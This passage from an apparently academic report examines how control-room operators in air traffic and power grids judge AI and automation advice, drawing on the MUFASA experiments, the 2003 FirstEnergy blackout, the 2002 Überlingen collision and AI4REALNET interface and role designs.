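2. Controllers met the conflicts again, now with advisories that they believed came from software. Half were based on the controller's own earlier solutions and half on a colleague's different but safe solution. Controllers could accept an advisory or reject it and do something else.

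Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a description of the follow-up project, reports that they still rejected 61 of the 256 advisories based on their own solutions (23.8%).

The experiment cannot show whether these controllers were prejudiced against machines, because it did not include a condition in which they knew that a solution was their own. Without that comparison, nobody can say how many they would have rejected anyway. Westin, Borst and Hilburn also explain in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* that some advisories were averages of a controller's repeated solutions rather than exact copies, so a controller might have rejected a solution she had never used in quite that form.

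The follow-up tested the suspected prejudice directly. Five experienced Swedish controllers received advisories labelled as coming from either a controller or automation. They accepted 19 out of 20, so acceptance could hardly differ between the labels. In questionnaires, however, they rated the supposedly human solutions as safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels. With so few participants, this is only a hint that a label can influence an operator's idea of what she would have done herself.

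In a separate test of how the display affected acceptance, nine Swedish trainees accepted 14 of 18 advisories based on their own style and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Another explanation for the rejections is that controllers do not always solve the same conflict in the same way. Westin and colleagues checked this with all 14 Swedish participants, who each faced the same conflict four times. How consistent they were depended on how the researchers described a solution. Seven always sent the aircraft they turned behind the other one, four always sent it in front, and three did each twice. But only three participants always turned the same aircraft to the right. Across all the MUFASA experiments, Westin similarly found that controllers were consistent in their broad strategy but varied in details such as the direction and exact angle of a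 turn.

This variation could explain many of the rejections at Shannon. A controller who always sends one aircraft behind the other may turn it by 35 degrees today and 20 degrees next week. If she sees the larger turn on a day she prefers the smaller one, she may reject it. However, the trainees also accepted most of their colleagues' solutions, so a controller does not usually reject an advisory that differs from what she has in mind.

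The controllers who rated themselves as more consistent generally were more consistent in whether they sent the turned aircraft in front or behind (Kendall's tau = 0.49). Ignoring ties, this means that in about three out of four pairs of controllers, the one with the higher self-rating was also the more consistent one.

Controllers' self-knowledge looks much worse on another measure. Seven participants consistently produced solutions in which aircraft A passed behind aircraft B. When asked afterwards how they would prefer to solve the conflict, none said they would take A behind B, and four said they would take B behind A. This may be a real gap between what controllers do and what they think they do, or it may come from how they describe their solutions. A controller can make A pass behind B by turning B in front of A, and may think of that as "turning B ahead". Westin and colleagues add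 that controllers find it hard to explain their choices and often call a solution "obvious".

These experiments provide evidence about one part of the self-model, knowledge of one's own habits, but much less about ability. The rejected advisories were workable, and the controller's new choice may have been just as safe or better. A controller who rejects advice because "I would never do it that way" may be wrong about herself without making a bad decision. But her reason is weaker than she thinks, and she should look for another, such as a third aircraft that the proposed turn brings too close.

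### Tiredness and responsibility

An operator's accuracy can also change within a single shift. If she is right in 75% of unusual cases when rested but only 55% at four in the morning, she should override the AI at the start of the night and accept its advice at the end. To do so, she has to notice that her accuracy has fallen. In the 1999 simulation of reduced involvement, controllers felt less burdened while monitoring traffic but did not notice that their awareness had fallen. Monitoring caused this, not tiredness, but it shows that a comfortable controller can misjudge her own state. Westin and colleagues mention tiredness, motivation and learning as possible reasons why a controller's solutions vary, but their 90-minute sessions were not designed to separate these influences.

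Feeling responsible can change an operator's decision even if she judges her ability correctly. In the original example, she was wrong in 25% of unusual cases and the AI in 42%. If she expects twice as much blame for a mistake of her own as for one she made by following the software, her expected blame is 0.25 × 2 = 0.50 for overriding and 0.42 for accepting. She will then accept advice she knows is worse for the grid. The problem is how her employer treats the two kinds of mistake, so more accurate self-knowledge would not help.

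Two participants in the Swedish experiment agreed with the statement that they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. This hints at such deference but doesn't indicate its cause. Controllers can do this in a simulation without endangering anyone, so the same people might be stricter with real traffic.

The first MUFASA experiment varied who had the final say, so it could have shown more about responsibility. In one version the system needed the controller's consent before acting, and in the other it acted unless the controller objected. The statistical analysis merged the two versions, so the reported results do not show whether controllers were more willing to back their own judgement when the decision was explicitly theirs.

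## How a fault in one model spreads to the others

Operators can use each of their mental models to check the others. An operator who knows her grid may notice that a recommended plan makes no sense, and a call from a neighbouring operator may reveal that her screen is wrong. But an error in one model can also cause errors in the others. If she wrongly believes that her software is working, she may misread the network, distrust a neighbour who is right and see no reason to check.

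Official investigations of a 2003 blackout in North America and a 2002 mid-air collision over southern Germany provide detailed timelines for testing this account. The investigators did not measure mental models or use AI4REALNET's scheme, so assigning each failure to one of the four models is an interpretation of their evidence.

### How the error spreads

Suppose a grid operator's alarm program has stopped, and nothing on her screen shows it.

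1. She believes the program will warn her if a line disconnects. Her model of the tool was right yesterday and is wrong today.
2. A line disconnects without an alarm. She still pictures it in service. She understands the grid as well as ever, but her picture of its current state is out of date.
3. A neighbour rings to say that the line is out. Since her screen shows nothing unusual, she decides that he has misread something or that the fault is on his side. She now underestimates what he knows.
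4. Confident that she is right, she doesn't look up the state of the line or mention the call to anyone. Her self-model is wrong too, because she overestimates her own accuracy.

Doubting the neighbour can be reasonable, given what she believes about the alarm. Suppose calls like his are right nine times out of ten, so the odds that the line is out are 9 to 1. A working alarm would report 99% of such failures and never go off without one. Its silence changes the odds to

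9 × 0.01 = 0.09 to 1,

or a probability of about 8%. But if she allows a 5% chance that the alarm has stopped working, the chance of silence when the line is out rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06. The odds become

9 × 0.06 = 0.54 to 1,

or about 35%, which is easily enough to justify a look at the line.

A second, independent call that is nine times as likely if the line is out as if it isn't would raise the 8% to 45% and the 35% to 83%. If a colleague takes that call and doesn't mention it, two operators can each dismiss a warning that they would have taken seriously if they had shared what they knew.

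### FirstEnergy, 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy, an electricity company, ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron in Ohio. Problems there grew into a blackout in an area with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The neighbouring company AEP and two regional coordinators, MISO (for FirstEnergy) and PJM (for AEP), were also watching parts of the same grid. The table gives local times.

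| Time | What happened | Model at fault (interpretation) |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls, and neither operators nor computer staff realise it. | tool: operators take silence to mean that nothing has changed |
| 14:32 | AEP asks about a shared line that disconnected and reconnected at 14:27. FirstEnergy has no alarm or record of it. | colleagues: the operator dismisses AEP's information |
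| 14:41–14:54 | The main server fails, then its backup. Computer staff receive automatic messages but do not tell the operators. | colleagues: neither group knows what the other needs or is doing |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line disconnects after contact with a tree. | network: operators' picture of the grid is now wrong |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it, but the alarms are still frozen. | tool: computer staff do not check with the operators |
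| 15:19 | AEP calls again about the shared line. The operator replies that he has no alarms and sees no problem. | self: he relies on his own picture |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line disconnects after contact with a tree. | network: the picture falls further behind |
| 15:35–15:36 | Power stations report electrical disturbances, and MISO calls about a possible overload. | colleagues and self: operators suspect someone else's system |
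| 15:42 | An operator tells computer staff that nothing seems to be updating. | tool: the belief begins to change |

The alarms failed before the grid was in serious trouble. At 15:05, just before the Harding–Chamberlin line disconnected, the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. Harding–Chamberlin was carrying only 44% of its rated load, so its loading did not indicate a problem. After Hanna–Juniper also failed, the load on the shared line, Star–South Canton, rose from an estimated 82% to 120% of its normal rating. Star–South Canton disconnected for good at 15:41.

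The operators' own computer system still held much of the information they needed, and it generally kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to AEP and MISO. Without alarms, however, operators had to search many separate displays for changes, and they did not know they needed to. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could also take as long as 59 seconds. Some paper charts kept scrolling but showed only a flat line at the last valid reading, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

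When AEP first called, at 14:32, checking the line it asked about might not have shown whether the line had disconnected. The line had already reconnected, so it would probably have looked normal, and the event log had failed along with the alarms. By the second call, at 15:19, a wider check could have revealed that Harding–Chamberlin was out. FirstEnergy also had a program for calculating the effects of further failures, but it had had trouble running it automatically since 1995. Staff were expected to run it by hand when they had questions about the grid. The program was probably available that afternoon, but nobody consulted it, and operators who believed their grid was healthy had little reason to.

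The Task Force described part of this chain when it concluded that operators unknowingly used outdated information to discount what others told them about the growing problems. It listed inadequate situational awareness at FirstEnergy as one of four groups of causes. It also found that operators took so long to put the clues together mainly because they rarely shared them with each other. One operator worked across the hall from the others, and they kept separate handwritten logs. The man who reported the computer trouble at 15:42 apparently did not tell the other operators then.

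The doubt may also have spread to AEP. A minute after FirstEnergy denied any problem for the second time, AEP dismissed the readings from its own equipment as a "fluke", although a technician had confirmed that the line had disconnected. The timing suggests that FirstEnergy's confidence influenced AEP, but the investigators do not establish this.

At MISO, an error spread in the opposite direction, as a wrong belief about the network made a piece of software look faulty. The software was a state estimator, which combines measurements into a consistent picture of the grid. An analyst had switched off its automatic runs to fix a problem, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. When staff restarted the runs at about 14:40, the program could not find a solution because it wrongly listed a line in southern Ohio as in service. An engineer suspected the line, but at 15:09 an operator told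 him that it was in service. The engineer then spent about 20 minutes trying to make the program work on that assumption, until a call to PJM established that the line was out.

FirstEnergy's staff did not immediately correct their picture of the network when they discovered that the alarms had failed. At about 15:45, the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. Yet when PJM called at 15:56 about an overload on FirstEnergy's Sammis–Star line, FirstEnergy could not confirm it and still thought the trouble was elsewhere. Someone there said, "AEP must have lost some major stuff." Sammis–Star disconnected at 16:05:57, and the failures began to spread far beyond Ohio. The investigators calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented the wider blackout.

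Even with a working alarm, the operators might not have done this. FirstEnergy had not properly studied how vulnerable the area was to voltage collapse, and its plans for cutting demand were meant mainly for energy shortages. Its operators had learned on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training. Their lasting model of the network may therefore have been too weak for this emergency, and their picture of its current state was also out of date.

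The FirstEnergy case supports the proposed chain quite well because the phone recordings show operators rejecting correct information during the events. The recordings are less clear about why each person rejected it. In the out-of-the-loop experiments, people were slow to notice what automation had missed, but FirstEnergy's operators missed problems even after several people had phoned to tell them.

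### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on board. A control centre in Zurich, run by the Swiss company Skyguide, was responsible for both aircraft. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) published its findings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

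One controller was handling all the traffic from two neighbouring workstations while his colleague rested in a lounge. At 21:13 UTC (23:13 local time), technicians who were changing how the airspace was divided began switching his radar display to a backup mode, which removed the visual warning of conflicts between aircraft. At 21:23 he also lost the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The backup telephone system had a fault, and he tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen airport about a delayed Airbus.

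A memorandum said that controllers would have to use the backup mode but did not explicitly say that the visual warning would be missing. The controllers had time to read the documents about the work but had not done so. The BFU considered this relatively unimportant because the documents did not explain how the work would affect the equipment. The system manager's briefing to the controllers also left out important details. The controller's model of the tool was therefore probably incomplete, but this does not prove that he was counting on the visual warning.

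The loss of the visual warning mattered. It normally appeared 120 seconds before two aircraft would come within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. The Tupolev and the Boeing were closing at about 710 knots, or 0.197 nautical miles per second, so they would cover the last 6.5 miles in

6.5 ÷ 0.197 ≈ 33 seconds.

The warning should therefore have appeared about 153 seconds before the collision, at around 21:33:00. According to the BFU, 21:33:49 was the last moment at which a normal descent could have restored the required separation. The controller would thus have had roughly 50 seconds to act. An audible warning was still available, but it was set to sound only when the aircraft came within 6.5 miles of each other, and by then he had already told the Tupolev to descend.

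| Time | What happened | Model at fault (interpretation) |
|---|---|---|
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev crew reports flying at about 36,000 feet. The Boeing reached the same height 21 seconds earlier and is on a crossing path, 64 nautical miles away. | network: the controller's traffic picture lacks the conflict |
| 21:33:49 | The time for a normal descent runs out while he is dealing with the Airbus. | self: he may overestimate how much he can handle alone |
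| 21:34:49 | He tells the Tupolev to descend. | network: he has seen the conflict, but too late |
| 21:34:56 | Collision-avoidance equipment tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. | colleagues and tool: he does not know what the crews have been told |
| 21:35:03 | He repeats his instruction and tells the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft is on their right. It is on their left. | network: his error confuses the crew |
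| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but he does not hear it. | colleagues: he misses what the Boeing crew is doing |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet. | |

Each aircraft has its own collision-avoidance equipment, called TCAS, which gives the pilots instructions if a collision threatens. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. The Boeing crew followed their TCAS instruction and also descended. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS instructions accurately.

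Each decision depended on an assumption about what someone else would do. The controller's instruction would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level, and the Boeing's descent would have done so if the Tupolev had climbed. The Tupolev crew probably assumed that the controller had a more complete picture than he did. But the rules for responding to TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew did not make their decision only because they misunderstood the equipment.

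When the controller saw the Tupolev begin to descend, he considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. His confidence may have stopped him from checking further, but by then another look at the radar would have helped little. The display updated every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision. The Boeing crew's radio message came earlier, but only 13 seconds before the collision.

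The controller's knowledge of his colleagues was also incomplete. He believed the system manager had gone home at the end of his shift, but a system manager and a coordinator from the centre's management were nearby. Nobody had explained their tasks to the controller. The system manager could have suggested another way to reach Friedrichshafen. An assistant was also on duty and could have taken over the calls, but the BFU says the controller had too little time to consider this.

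Swissinfo reported that controllers in Karlsruhe, a German control centre, received an automatic warning that the aircraft were on a collision course. They rang Zurich three times in the last 48 seconds, but the controller there did not answer. The main telephone system was technically working again by then, but nobody had told him that he could use it. Zurich had also not told neighbouring control centres about the maintenance. Karlsruhe's warning never reached the controller, whereas FirstEnergy's operators received a colleague's warning and judged it to be mistaken.

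The BFU named two immediate causes: air traffic control did not notice the conflict in time, and the Tupolev crew followed the controller's instruction to descend against the instruction from TCAS. It also listed three systemic causes. The rules for using TCAS were inconsistent, Skyguide's management had not ensured that every open workstation was staffed at night, and it had for years tolerated controllers working alone. The BFU found that this controller could not do all his tasks safely, and that he underestimated the effects of dividing his attention.

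The collision is therefore weaker support for the chain than the FirstEnergy case. Both involved missing information and poor knowledge of what colleagues were doing, but the Zurich controller could have missed the conflict because he was busy with another aircraft, even without a mistaken belief about his equipment.

### Do mental models distract from organisational faults?

A critic could describe every row in the two tables without mentioning mental models. FirstEnergy's alarm system could not warn anyone that it had failed, and its control room had no wall map of the grid and no effective backup for monitoring it. In Zurich, one controller was doing work meant for several people. Saying that these people had faulty mental models may make their employers' decisions look like personal weaknesses, and managers may then pay for a training course instead of a second controller.

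The investigators' own conclusions strongly support this objection. The Task Force linked causes to the organisations responsible for anticipating problems, and blamed faulty company policies and poor compliance with industry rules. The three main FirstEnergy lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:41 had all touched overgrown trees. If the trees had been properly cut, those lines would have stayed in service that afternoon, whatever the operators believed about their alarms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the investigators made 46 recommendations, with mandatory reliability rules at the top of the list.

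Two press reports on the same investigation into the collision show how easily the emphasis can change. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* presented human error as the primary cause. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* called Skyguide the most widely criticised party and reported that the company accepted failings in its controller training and safety management.

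The organisational explanation is stronger for Überlingen. A second controller at the desk could have noticed the conflict even if neither had understood the maintenance any better. At FirstEnergy, equipment and procedures explain why the operators lacked alarms, but not fully why they dismissed correct information from people who still had it. The operators' belief that silent alarms meant the network was safe helps explain this. The company could counter that belief by making a failed alarm obvious to everyone in the room.

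Hindsight is another problem, because anyone who knows how the afternoon ended can attribute each mistake to a faulty mental model, and nobody can go back and test the people involved. *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) begins with a more detailed timeline from the perspectives of the controller and both crews. This is a useful precaution because it separates what each person could have known from what investigators learned later.

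Disasters are also a biased sample. If a neighbour's call leads an operator to discover a dead alarm and reconnect a line, there will probably be no blackout and so no public investigation. These two cases can show how errors might spread from one model to another, but not how often they do, or how often a good model in one area stops an error that began in another.

### What carries over to AI advice

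Neither case involved modern AI. FirstEnergy's alarms reported measurements outside set limits and changes in the state of equipment, and TCAS followed a programmed procedure. But an operator who receives AI advice also needs to know whether the software is running and how old its data are. FirstEnergy's frozen charts at least showed a suspiciously flat line. A planning tool that received frozen measurements could keep producing varied, plausible plans, and the operator might then think that a neighbour who described the grid correctly was mistaken.

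TCAS also resembles an AI adviser that instructs one person without telling the others, like the programs in the earlier example, whose separate plans would together have overloaded a shared line. People who receive conflicting instructions, as the Tupolev crew did, need to know in advance which to follow.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to how the tools fail. FirstEnergy's alarms stopped completely, so a test that triggered one alarm would have exposed the fault. An AI can pass such a test and still give bad advice in unusual cases, so operators need to know which cases it is likely to get wrong as well as whether it is working.

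Extra time does not necessarily prevent the error from spreading. The Zurich controller had less than a minute after he noticed the conflict, but FirstEnergy's operators had 94 minutes between AEP's first call and the loss of Sammis–Star. A grid operator who reviews the next day's plans in the evening has even longer, but that time will help only if something prompts her to question her picture of the grid.

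It is unclear whether any public investigation up to October 2026 concerns AI decision support in a power grid, railway or air traffic control room. Few such tools are in daily use, so there may have been little to investigate. Investigators of a future incident would need a record of what the software recommended, which data it used and what each operator could see at the time. They would also need to ask the operators soon afterwards what they had believed about the software and each other, because computer logs do not record that.

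## Designs and training meant to strengthen the models

A grid operator who reviews tomorrow's plans in the evening has time to find a mistake, but she will look for one only if something prompts her to. Designers can build such prompts into the software, and employers can build them into her job and training. An operator may like these prompts, and accept more of the AI's advice because of them, without understanding anything better.

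### Can people judge advice they could not have produced?

AI4REALNET's designs start from the claim that software often overtaxes people when it recommends an action and leaves them to accept or reject it. Wäfler, Hamouche and Eisenegger (2025) argue this in *The supportive AI framework*. They call judging the recommendation an impossible task, because it takes into account far more data than a person can consider. Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, add that better AI makes this harder, because the remaining errors are more difficult to recognise.

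Software can find plans that operators would not. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review, cites a 2016 study of the American PJM grid in which computed switching solutions outperformed those based on operators' prior knowledge and offline studies. An operator who approves only plans she would have thought of herself might reject some of the best ones.

But checking a plan is much easier than finding one. Suppose a tool controls nine substations with one coupler each and may open up to three couplers. It can choose from

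1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130 configurations.

If the configuration could change every hour, there would be 130²⁴ possible plans for a day, a number with 51 digits. To check one plan, the operator needs simulated power flows for all 24 hours, which a computer can provide. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an assistant that ranks possible switching actions, which the operator tests in a simulation before choosing. The ranking takes less than a second, leaving the operator most of her time for testing.

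Even an imperfect check helps. Say 10 of every 100 recommendations are bad, and the check exposes seven of them but also makes the operator reject 5% of the 90 good ones. She accepts 85.5 good recommendations and 3 bad ones, so the share of bad advice among what she accepts falls from 10% to

3 ÷ 88.5 ≈ 3.4%.

The check doesn't show whether a better plan exists. If the simulation uses the same forecast as the AI, it also won't reveal an error in that forecast. "Impossible" is too strong for a switching plan whose effects she can simulate, but closer to the truth for a prediction she can't test before she has to act on it.

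Explaining how the AI reached its answer is a weaker remedy. Hamouche and colleagues assume that people normally neither understand AI suggestions for complex problems nor engage with the explanations. In Narayanan and Feigh's storm-relief experiment, people who were told why the agents made mistakes agreed with them more often but were no better at judging their suggestions. In the Mars-landing experiment, people who could see the landing conditions accepted bad advice less often. Neither experiment involved control-room operators, but together they suggest giving people a way to check advice before explaining how the AI reached it.

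### Four kinds of support

The Supportive AI Framework describes four modes in which software can support a person's thinking. The examples in the table adapt suggestions by Hamouche and colleagues and by Leyli-abadi and colleagues.

| Mode | Control-room example | Mental model it could improve |
|---|---|---|
| transparency: the software provides information or explanations | a dispatcher sees how a decision affects neighbouring areas | network and colleagues |
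| exploration: the person tries out ideas | a grid operator enters her own switching plan and compares it with the tool's | network and AI |
| animation: the software prompts the person to think | an alert tells her that the tool is recommending an action it has not recommended before, and asks whether it fits what she knows | AI and network |
| mirroring: the software shows people patterns in their own behaviour | a controller sees that her traffic predictions tend to be too optimistic | self |

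The last column is partly an interpretation, because the framework links mirroring to people's awareness of their own biases but does not assign each of the other modes to a particular mental model.

Hamouche and colleagues combine the modes with a theory in which people learn by having an experience, reflecting on it, forming a general rule and testing the rule. With invented numbers, a grid operator could go through these steps:

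1. She predicts that opening a coupler will reduce a line's loading to 85%. The simulation gives 97%.
2. The software asks what led her to expect 85% and shows that she never looked at the solar forecast.
3. She writes a rule about opening that coupler on sunny days. The software uses similar past cases to suggest an exception, for when a neighbouring line is out.
4. She tries the rule on several other days in a simulator.

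A tool that displayed only the 97% would have given her the right answer without showing her what she had overlooked. The steps also take time, so they suit an evening review or a training session better than a live emergency.

Mirroring needs many decisions before it can show a habit. Suppose an operator has chosen the plan with fewer switches in 14 of 20 cases. Someone with no preference would choose it 14 or more times about 6% of the time, so the pattern could still be chance. At one case a week, 20 decisions would take almost five months. Her choices alone also can't establish whether she is biased or has a good reason to avoid switching.

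Some of the proposed functions draw on other operators, for example by showing where experts looked or which strategies worked for them. A trainee could learn from these how colleagues usually approach a problem, but not what an operator in the next control room currently intends to do. If everyone copied the same expert, they would also overlook whatever that expert overlooks.

The framework is a set of design ideas, and neither paper tests whether the modes improve understanding, performance or acceptance. Some of the modes could work against each other. An operator who is given the answer before the question has little reason to think the question through, so a designer who wants her to learn should ask for her prediction first.

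### What GridOptions' users did

GridOptions already lets the operator compare several plans instead of accepting or rejecting one. Its designers describe it as a form of "evaluative AI", an approach proposed by the computer scientist Tim Miller, in which software provides evidence for and against several options. The operator weighs each plan's effect on loading against its complexity. In the earlier choice between Plan A and Plan B, she can see what she would gain from the extra switching, which a single recommendation would not show.

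GridOptions offers only part of what evaluative AI could provide. In an example by Zinsli and colleagues, the person proposes the options and the AI supplies evidence about them. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list letting operators enter their own plans as a possible improvement to GridOptions, and Koster and colleagues have sketched a version that operators could steer. Without a way to enter their own plans, operators can compare the tool's suggestions with each other but cannot use it to test their own ideas.

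In the paper that introduced the tool, Viebahn and colleagues reported that its strategies were significantly better than the ones operators already knew. This result concerns only the strategies. A later user test covered operators' experience with the software, and the table gives its scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the researchers measured | Average score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| success in the guided sub-tasks | 90 | 8 |
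| trust | 69 | 8 |
| usability | 92 | 3 |
| workload | 0 | 3 |
| match between operators' steps and the designers' expectations | 100 | 3 |
| similarity of the steps between operators | 99 | 3 |

None of the eight operators failed a sub-task. Two needed help only with the last ones, which concerned substation drawings, and another two needed help more often. The sub-tasks tested whether operators could navigate the tool, so the score of 90 does not mean they chose good plans 90% of the time.

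The usability and workload scores are weaker evidence, because Viebahn and colleagues chose two of those three operators for their excellent results in the first session, to keep unfamiliarity with the tool from affecting the scores. They added the third, who had lower results, as a check. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how a less confident user would manage. Operators can also find a task easy without understanding it well. Controllers in the 1999 simulation felt less burdened when they were monitoring traffic, although they knew less about it.

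The perfect match with the steps the designers expected can also be misleading. An operator who paused to phone a neighbour or questioned the forecast would have departed from those steps, but might have made a better decision. Operators had no need to do either in the test, because the researchers included no case in which the tool gave a poor solution. The researchers suggest adding such cases in future.

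In the questionnaire, operators reported little familiarity with AI tools. They were neutral about relying on AI but positive about its potential to support their work, and they differed in how much transparency they wanted. The test is good evidence that this small group could use GridOptions and was fairly willing to. No one has tested the designers' claim that showing several options prevents people from relying too much or too little on the tool. To test it, researchers would have to mix good and bad sets of plans and compare the decisions of operators who saw one recommendation with those of operators who saw several.

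### AI4REALNET's results so far

The GridOptions study appears to be the only test with operators among the publications CORDIS lists for AI4REALNET. Most of the other titles concern algorithms, simulated environments or concepts. A CORDIS report on the project's work up to September 2025 describes new software, including "what-if" displays intended to help operators understand the network, and a protocol for evaluating the software. The report contains no results on what operators learned from the displays.

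The project's 2026 papers on learning and role design do not fill this gap. Hamouche and colleagues write that AI4REALNET still aims to prove the concept in evaluation studies, and Zinsli and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented company. The two planned validation campaigns may provide the missing results.

### Showing controllers what an agent is doing

Air traffic controllers have tested a more specific form of transparency. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), UK controllers said what they were thinking as they watched Project Bluebird's two agents, Hawk and Falcon, handle simulated traffic. The display highlighted "relevant aircraft", those that restrict what the agent can safely do with a given aircraft. It also listed each agent's recent instructions and showed Falcon's planned flight paths. Hawk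 doesn't plan beyond its next instruction, so controllers had to infer its intentions from what it had done so far.

Highlighting the aircraft that Hawk treated as relevant helped controllers diagnose one of its mistakes. Hawk had included a slower aircraft because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers pointed out that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by one nautical mile every five minutes, so they considered Hawk too cautious. If they had seen only its instructions, they might have noticed the caution without finding the cause.

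The controllers could not tell from the display why Hawk kept steering one aircraft after they thought the aircraft should have returned to its own navigation. Overall, they still found Hawk easier to interpret than Falcon, which plans for many aircraft at once. One controller described Falcon's display as "a lot to interpret". Even with complete information about a plan, an operator may have too little time to use it.

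Greater transparency did not always make controllers trust the agents more. When an agent repeatedly failed to act early on a pair of aircraft, one controller became increasingly negative about it. If the criticism was correct, transparency worked as it should, but this result would count as a failure in a study that measured success by rising trust. Controllers also judged whether the agents met their own standards of good controlling, so a safe agent could still lose their trust.

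Procter and colleagues call these findings preliminary and do not say how many controllers took part. The comments are reasonable evidence that the display helped controllers interpret some decisions. The researchers did not compare the display with one that lacked these features, or ask controllers to predict the agents' next instructions, so it is uncertain how much the controllers' mental models improved. The study did not measure whether controllers' own decisions became safer.

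Designers can also try to make the agent easier to follow. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, which controls aircraft on predefined routes with parallel lanes. When two aircraft will come too close, Mallard takes a standard remedy, such as moving both to other lanes, from a list based on controllers' reasoning. It then simulates the whole sector to check whether the remedy causes another conflict. The simulation covers changes in the wind, slow responses by pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact. If the remedy fails in the simulation, Mallard tries a different one.

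A controller can trace each of Mallard's instructions to the conflict it addresses and the remedy the agent chose. This could give her a more accurate mental model of the agent than an explanation written afterwards, because the steps she sees are the ones that produced the decision. But she may recognise a remedy without realising that Mallard chose it for an unfamiliar reason, especially after it has rejected several others. Kent and colleagues report that early walkthroughs with UK controllers suggested that Mallard's behaviour matched expert reasoning. That is encouraging for acceptance, but a controller can find a decision sensible even if she could not have predicted it.

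### Advice in a controller's own style

If controllers prefer familiar solutions, software could imitate how they solve problems. MUFASA tested this by replaying controllers' own solutions as advice. MAHALO, a later European project, used machine learning to pursue two ideas, matching advice to a controller's style and making advice transparent. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on transparent and personalised AI among tools for reducing controllers' workload. They do not report its effects, so the citation is not evidence that either idea improved understanding, performance or even acceptance.

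Familiar solutions and transparent displays could easily have different effects. A controller who usually turns one aircraft behind another may accept the same solution from software at once, without learning why the software chose it. A transparent display of an unfamiliar solution might make her slower and less willing to accept it, but teach her more. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test familiar and unfamiliar solutions, each with and without the transparent display.

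Personalised advice can also repeat a controller's mistakes. Suppose her first choice is unsafe in 10 of every 100 conflicts. If the software's advice is also unsafe in 10, but its errors are independent of hers, both will be unsafe in only one conflict on average. In the other nine where she is wrong, the software will recommend something safe, and the disagreement could make her look again. If the software copies her perfectly, she will accept more of its advice, but it will repeat all 10 of her mistakes and so help her less.

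Real software would not copy her so exactly, and designers could have it imitate her style only when choosing among solutions that a separate check had found safe. A successful test would still need to measure errors as well as how often controllers accept the advice. Researchers should also ask controllers to predict when the software would choose differently from them, because controllers who usually find the advice familiar may come to expect that it always will be.

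### Displays that show the limits on action

An ecological interface displays a physical system's limits as well as its current state. The operator can see which actions would stay within those limits and choose among them, without the display having to recommend one.

In the earlier example of three equal lines, an ordinary display shows each at 73% of its limit. An ecological display could show the total transfer of 240 MW next to a boundary at 220 MW, the most that two lines could carry if the third failed. If one line were out for maintenance, the boundary would drop to 110 MW. An operator who remembered the old figure would see at once that it no longer applied.

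For an air traffic controller, such a display could shade the directions that would bring an aircraft too close to another. If the two are 20 nautical miles apart and must stay at least 5 apart, one aircraft's motion relative to the other must not point within

arcsin(5 ÷ 20) ≈ 14.5°

of the line between them. The forbidden range is 29° wide. At a distance of 10 nautical miles it grows to 60°, so a controller who waits can see her options disappearing. The display converts these directions into headings and speeds, which saves her the geometry but still leaves her to choose.

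Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed the approach around 1990 for industrial plants. Early tests used a small simulated heating process, and researchers in Delft later developed versions for air traffic control. For the power grid, Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an analysis by Hilliard and others that links equipment to the purposes it serves and to its effects on other parts of the system. Designers can use such an analysis to decide what an ecological display should contain, but it does not test whether operators do better with one.

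Tests of this kind of display usually compare how well people control a system or find faults in it with different screens. A better result shows that the display helps people while they are using it. They may also have improved their mental model, or they may just be reading the boundary from the screen. Researchers can tell which by removing the boundary after some weeks and asking people to draw it. In daily use, there is a risk that operators stop questioning the boundary, even though it depends on measurements and assumptions that can be wrong. If the measurements stopped updating, the display could show a safe region that no longer existed.

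### Roles that keep people practising

A good interface can't preserve a skill that the operator's job no longer requires, so Zinsli and colleagues propose designing the operator's role before the interface. A team of operators, psychologists and AI specialists first records how people do each part of the task and what they have to know. It then lists what AI could do and considers what would be left for the person. If a role would let important knowledge fade, the team changes the role before designing the interface.

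The team rates each part of the task on two criteria, knowledge and learning. The knowledge rating is high if people regularly apply what they know and low if they rarely do. The learning rating is high if they can gain experience, reflect on it and test what they have learned. Both ratings describe the opportunities a role provides, not whether anyone has the knowledge.

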